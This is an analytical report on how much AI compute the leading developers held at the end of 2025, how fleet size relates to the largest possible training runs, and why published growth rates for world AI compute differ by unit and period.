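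Anthropic's estimated capacity, 68% of OpenAI's, is more plausible than the lower figure implied by its spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If its capacity were also 42% of OpenAI's, it would have about 730,000 H100e. But the two Project Rainier sites alone probably gave it 500,000 to 700,000, which would leave little for all the other chips it rents from Amazon and Google, even if Epoch's count of those sites is somewhat high. Anthropic's chips are also cheaper than OpenAI's, and much of its growth may have come late in the year, both of which would lower its 2025 spending relative to its capacity.

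Google's chips are much better documented than DeepMind's share of them. Epoch starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69% were running, or 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. That half includes the Gemini models that DeepMind makes for business customers, as well as chips rented to other companies. Epoch assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

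3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 35% and 57% are mostly guesswork. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research used about 40% of Google's compute. If the cloud business used half, only 10% would remain for Google's consumer chatbot, search, advertising and everything else. That seems too little, so either the 40% is too high or the two figures measure different things.

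Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion of spending in 2025 in a category that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google pays less than OpenAI for the same amount of compute. These figures suggest that DeepMind gets a large share of Google's compute, but we can't calculate the percentage from them because Alphabet doesn't separate compute from salaries and other costs.

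Meta also divides its chips between its AI laboratory and other uses, such as recommendation systems. About 1.7 million of its 2.3 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the laboratory had 52% of those running, plus about 90,000 rented H100e. The evidence for the 52% includes offhand remarks on a podcast that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of Meta's new compute in 2025 to the laboratory. Epoch's range for the laboratory's share is 33% to 80%, which it calls "pretty rough".

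| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
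| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about two sites |

For DeepMind and for Meta's laboratory, the share contributes more uncertainty than the number of owned chips. The top of the interval is 1.4 times the bottom for Google's owned chips and 2.1 times the bottom for DeepMind's share. For Meta, the ratios are 1.5 and 2.5.

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is therefore slight. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the intervals imply about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute. The same calculation gives about a 90% chance that it had more than Anthropic. Epoch is more confident than that, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

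### Under half of the world's compute

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if chips took one quarter to start running. On that assumption, the five developers used 38% of the H100e in operation, and OpenAI alone used 11%.

With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running. The estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta would also fall, which brings the total for the five to about 5.4 million, or 45%. The 6.1 million total assumes a shorter delay, so dividing it by 12 million, which gives 51%, mixes two assumptions. Epoch's conclusion that the five probably used less than half holds with either delay.

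Nobody has published a full breakdown of the rest. Part of it is the roughly 2.7 million H100e running at Google and Meta that did not go to the AI laboratories, although Google rented some of those to Anthropic. Chinese companies and smaller developers elsewhere train and run their own language models, and many firms run models that others have released openly. Image and video generation, biology and robotics also use AI chips. Cloud companies may use up to 5% of the world total to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms.

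These shares have probably risen since. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's almost sixfold, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, that would rent 1.8 to 3 million H100e for the quarter, more than the median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. The conversion is rough because rental prices rose in 2026 and Anthropic may have paid a large premium for Colossus 1.

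### A training run worked through

A fleet's size limits how large a training run it can support in a given time. How close a developer gets to that limit depends on utilisation, the fraction of the chips' rated speed that they achieve.

An H100 is rated at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rating, and 90 days are 7.8 million seconds. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform:

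100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Utilisation of 35% is realistic for a well-run job but not for every kind of training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for the main stage of training on H800s, which exchange data more slowly than H100s. They assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts. At 10% utilisation, the same 100,000 chips would perform only 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

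OpenAI's whole fleet of 1.74 million H100e could in theory have done about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in a single three-month training run at the end of 2025. The 90% interval for the fleet's size gives a range of 3.4 to 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP. The central figure is more than nine times the compute of the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### After inference, experiments and distance

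OpenAI could not have used its whole fleet for training, because it also had to serve about a billion people. Epoch estimates from reported spending that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. The other half, about 870,000 H100e, was available for research and development and could perform 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP over 90 days.

Most research compute doesn't go into the runs that produce released models. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. The $5 billion figure is uncertain because it comes from documents shown to investors before the year ended and depends on how OpenAI spread research costs over several years.

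Denain and Wu found that final training runs took similar shares of research compute spending at two Chinese developers that disclose this spending in stock-market filings, with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They compared reported spending over twelve months with the estimated cost of the models released in a period starting one quarter later. A company behind the leaders could need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works. That would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on the uncertain cost of one video model.

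These are shares of spending, but they are a reasonable guide to shares of chip time because developers rent chips by the hour. The size of the largest run also depends on whether a developer does one big run or several smaller ones. The table applies the shares to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and assumes the fleet stays the same size for a year.

| Use of the fleet | H100e in use for 90 days | Training compute |
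|---|---|---|
| Everything in one run | 1.74 million | 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| All research compute in one run | 870,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A year's final training in one run, at MiniMax's share | 800,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A year's final training in one run, at OpenAI's 2024 share | 340,000 | 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Four equal runs in succession, at OpenAI's 2024 share | 84,000 | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP each |

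Plausible allocations of the same fleet give a largest run of anywhere from 2.3 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^27, a range of more than a factor of nine. The interval for the fleet itself spans only a factor of 1.75, so better chip counts would do little to narrow an estimate of OpenAI's largest run.

One year's allocation also doesn't reliably predict the next year's. Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. Anthropic's allocation shifted away from inference, according to figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to prepare for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that serving customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later. At least $5.9 billion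 of the $8.9 billion spent in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that compute.

Distance between sites also limits the compute available for a training run, because chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, which is much easier within one site. The Abilene campus, the only Stargate site running in 2025, had about 250,000 H100e that September. That is enough for 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, one-seventh of what the whole fleet could do. A developer can link several sites, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its fleet it could link. Anthropic's compute is also split among Trainiums, TPUs and Nvidia chips, which makes it harder to combine.

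This limit matters more if fleets grow faster than sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold in 2025.

### Known runs compared with their developers' fleets

Developers have used widely varying shares of their fleets for a single large training run. Meta trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model on 32,000 H100s, about 13% of the compute that its AI laboratory probably had at the end of 2024. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, all 200,000 chips that Colossus 1 had in early 2025 would have needed about 12 weeks to do this, so xAI may have used most of its fleet.

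OpenAI's GPT-4.5 falls between these two. Epoch estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily that year, it had about 200,000 H100e by mid-2024, so the run used 20–50% of the fleet. At the middle of Epoch's ranges for chips, duration and price, the run cost about $390 million, or four-fifths of what OpenAI spent on final training runs. The assumption that one run can take most of a year's final-training budget is therefore realistic.

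GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that forecasts of training compute based on fleet size can fail. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's fleet was growing rapidly. OpenAI's spending on research compute was also rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, GPT-5 may well have used more total compute than GPT-4.5.

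Epoch attributes this to a change in training methods. Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, as on the later stages. From around September 2024, new reasoning methods made the later stages far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let developers match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could therefore improve on GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for, with competitors such as Anthropic ahead in coding.

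OpenAI's earlier pattern of scaling would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pre-train GPT-5, according to Transformer. At 35% utilisation, that would take 370,000 H100s 90 days. OpenAI probably had around 800,000 H100e in mid-2025, about half of it for research, so the run was possible in principle, but it would have taken nearly all of OpenAI's research compute for three months and forced it to stop most of its experiments.

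Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but public estimates lag behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025, and in July its key findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Epoch AI has also projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but it got that number by extending a trend, not by counting runs. Some outsiders guess that the largest models of 2026 used about 10^27 FLOP. Such guesses usually start from the hardware a developer is likely to have, so they can't be used to test whether the size of a developer's fleet predicts how much compute it uses in a training run.

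## How the unit and the period change the measured growth rate, October and November 2026

Forecasts of future training runs often start from a growth rate for the world's AI compute. By October 2026 Epoch AI had published three such rates, with doubling times of 10, 7 and then 9 months. They differ mostly because they cover different quantities and periods, not because growth sped up and then slowed down.

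| Published | Quantity | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stock of working Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 2.2–2.5 | 10 months |
| January 2026 | Compute sold per quarter, all tracked designers | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 2.7–4.1 | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Compute sold per quarter, all tracked designers | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | none in Epoch's summary | 9 months |

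The last column follows from the growth rate:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth per year)

Epoch AI didn't yet have a sales model when it made the first estimate. Its census of clusters missed about 80% of the spending, so it scaled up the census's mix of chips to match Nvidia's data-centre revenue. It assumed that chips started running three months after their sale and lasted five years on average, then fitted an exponential curve to the combined 16-bit speed of the chips still working. It calculated the interval by repeating the estimate 500 times with randomly resampled clusters, so the interval mainly reflects which clusters happened to be in the census. Adding up the data by year instead of by quarter gave 2.1-fold growth, which is outside the interval.

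Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists the second estimate, from 9 January 2026, as "Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months". Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, although the title seems to describe the stock. The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. In Epoch's figures from late January 2026, these three made up 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024, so adding them raised that quarter's total by a third without any real growth.

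Epoch expected the missing years to have little effect on the growth rate, and a rough refit mostly supports that. A line through the 14 complete quarters in the late January data gives 3.9-fold growth a year with all designers and 3.6-fold with Nvidia and Google alone. (Including the incomplete quarters at either end lowers the first figure to 3.4, close to the published rate.)

### Stock and shipments

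Suppose the world has 200,000 H100e, and shipments surge in the second year before settling down to steady growth.

| Year | Shipments (H100e) | Growth | Stock at year-end (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | – | 300,000 | – |
| 2 | 600,000 | 6-fold | 900,000 | 3-fold |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 2.5-fold | 2.4 million | 2.7-fold |
| 4 | 3.75 million | 2.5-fold | 6.15 million | 2.6-fold |

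In the second year the stock grows half as fast as shipments because it still includes the older chips. After that it grows slightly faster than shipments, and the two rates gradually converge. Something similar happened in 2025, when the world's stock tripled while new compute grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. If the stock at the end of 2024 was 100 units, companies added 200 units in 2025 and 200 ÷ 2.7 = 74 in 2024. The stock's growth therefore slowed from 3.9-fold in 2024 (from 26 to 100 units) to 3-fold in 2025, even though shipments were still growing quickly.

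### The 2023 surge and the wait for Rubin

Sales rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, a 5.9-fold increase. Epoch AI attributes the surge to demand for training and inference after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a demand that Nvidia met with its new H100. A trend includes this surge if it starts in 2022 but not if it starts in 2024.

Most of the change in doubling time from 7 to 9 months comes from that choice of starting date. In the late January data, the seven quarters from the start of 2024 fit a growth rate of 2.7-fold a year, or a doubling time of just over eight months. So the October estimate of the growth rate is only a little lower than the January estimate would have been with the same starting date.

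The older Nvidia series barely shows the surge. Its stock of compute grew only 1.7-fold in 2023, the slowest year since 2019, and 2.7-fold in 2024. The three-month delay pushed part of the surge into 2024. The older method also assumed that chip prices fell by 30% a year, which probably helps explain why it added about 530,000 H100e in 2022, while the later sales model added roughly 300,000. Both methods still give a total of about 4 million H100e by the end of 2024.

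Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch found that the slowdown was not statistically significant. The period contains only about ten quarters, and growth varies a lot from one to the next, ranging from 12% to 43% per quarter in the late January data. A slowdown from threefold to twofold growth a year would lower the quarterly rate from 32% to 19%, which is a smaller change than the ordinary variation between quarters.

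New chip generations cause much of this variation. At Epoch's middle prices, an H100 cost $28,200 per H100e in 2024 and a B200 about $14,700, so customers who switched to Blackwell got 1.9 times as much compute for the same spending. The two fastest quarters, the last of 2024 and the first of 2025, were the first two in which Nvidia sold Blackwell chips in volume. Once most customers have switched, compute can grow only about as fast as spending until the next generation arrives.

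The October estimate relies on accounts that end in July 2026, when Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales. Nvidia took in nearly $20 billion from Rubin systems in the following quarter. If the apparent slowdown was only a gap between chip generations, growth should pick up again as those sales enter the data.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

Growth rates also depend on whether one measures electricity, money or computing speed. Computing speed grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months in computing capacity and every ten months in power. Epoch AI puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

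The H100e, which compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed, is a better measure of computing capacity than watts or dollars, but Epoch AI calls it "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". Epoch AI also notes that Blackwell chips are rated 10% higher in systems with Nvidia's own CPUs than when sold separately. The usual figure of 2.53 H100e for a B200 is the higher rating, so a B200 sold separately would count as about 2.3.

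Measuring chips by 8-bit rather than 16-bit speed usually makes little difference to their value in H100s, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of both the H100 and most other chips. An A100 is worth 0.32 of an H100 at either 8 or 16 bits. The exceptions are chips without a faster 8-bit mode. Google's TPU v4 runs at the same speed at 8 and 16 bits, so it is worth 0.14 of an H100 by 8-bit speed and 0.28 by 16-bit speed. Newer Blackwell chips also have a 4-bit mode, which the H100 lacks, so a B200 running 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed would be worth about five H100s.

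The H100e rating also leaves out memory speed, which is a larger omission. To produce each new word, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. If a step requires 2 milliseconds of arithmetic and 10 milliseconds of reading, and the chip does both at once, the step takes 10 milliseconds. Doubling the arithmetic speed would double the chip's H100e rating, but the step would still take 10 milliseconds. If the memory were twice as fast instead, the step would take 5 milliseconds and the rating would stay the same.

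The unit therefore doesn't reflect the extra memory in Nvidia's upgraded chips. An H200 counts the same as an H100, and a B300 the same as a B200.

Developers spread large models over many chips, so the speed of the links between chips matters. Chips in a rack of 72 can exchange data much faster than chips in separate servers, but the H100e total is the same for both. Software also affects utilisation. If one company's software reaches 35% of the rating and another's reaches 25%, the second company needs 40% more H100e to do the same work.

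### Huawei's 910C and China's total

Huawei's Ascend 910C is the clearest example of how an uncertain rating affects a compute estimate. Epoch assumes that the chip's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, which makes each one worth about 0.77 H100e. By Epoch's count, Huawei shipped 650,000 of them in 2024 and 2025, or about 500,000 H100e. If the 8-bit mode were no faster than the 16-bit mode, the total would be 250,000 H100e.

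That change would reduce Huawei's total through 2025 from about 700,000 to 450,000 H100e. China's total, including smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers, would fall from 1.96 million to 1.71 million, and its share of world compute from 9.8% to 8.7%. China's total measured by 16-bit speed would not depend on this assumption.

The published intervals don't cover an error of this size. For the first quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 910C chips at 115,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 97,000 to 136,000. Halving the 910C's rating would reduce the estimate to about 58,000, below that interval. Epoch warns readers not to take its Huawei intervals too literally.

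Accounting for memory could change China's total more, and in the opposite direction. If each of the roughly 1.5 million H20s in China counted as one H100 for running finished models, which is plausible given their fast memory, the total would rise by almost 1.3 million H100 equivalents. China's share would rise less steeply, because accounting for memory would also raise the value of newer chips elsewhere.

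### The Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a measure intended for this kind of comparison. Epoch AI describes the Inference Performance Index as a way to compare hardware for inference using memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Combined with the sales data, it gives an estimate of how much inference the world's chips can do. In simplified form:

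inference capacity = sum over chip types of (number of chips × inference performance per chip)

The H100e total has the same structure, but each chip's weight is its 8-bit speed.

Nine days later, Epoch reported that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, often using other software. It uses memory heavily because the model has to keep track of a long history.

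Agentic capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 and compute by a factor of 2.6, so agentic capacity per H100e rose by 77%. If both figures describe the total stock, then starting from one unit of each, companies added 3.6 units of agentic capacity and 1.6 units of compute. Each new H100e therefore provided 2.25 times as much agentic capacity as an existing one. Much of this improvement probably comes from the move from Hopper chips in servers of eight to Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and from the B300's extra memory.

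The index is therefore more useful than the H100e for estimating how many agents companies could run, but less useful for estimating the largest possible training run, which depends more on arithmetic. The 4.6-fold rate covers only one year, and some of the gain may come from a change in hardware design that companies can't repeat every year. Over three years, 4.6-fold annual growth would multiply capacity by 97, compared with 18 for 2.6-fold annual growth.

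### What the doubling time does to a three-year projection

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The stock had tripled that year, so about 13.3 million of those were new. The table projects the stock to the end of 2028 by applying each growth rate to the quantity it describes.

| Growth rate | Applied to | Stock at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (10 months) | Stock | 240 million H100e |
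| 2.5-fold (9 months) | Yearly shipments | 345 million H100e |
| 3.3-fold (7 months) | Yearly shipments | 690 million H100e |

The highest projection is nearly three times the lowest. The interval around the 7-month figure is wider still, and its ends give projections of about 415 million and 1.2 billion H100e. Confusing stock with shipments has a much smaller effect here. Mistakenly applying the 2.5-fold rate to the stock would give 313 million, about 9% too low.

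The 7-month projection is hard to believe because it would require so much electricity. At Blackwell's efficiency, 690 million H100e would need about 570 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone, whereas all AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. Even if computing speed per watt improved 1.4-fold a year, they would need around 210 gigawatts. The 2.5-fold rate is a better starting point for a projection because it covers all the tracked designers and leaves out the 2023 surge. It may be too low, though, if Rubin raises sales as sharply as Blackwell did.
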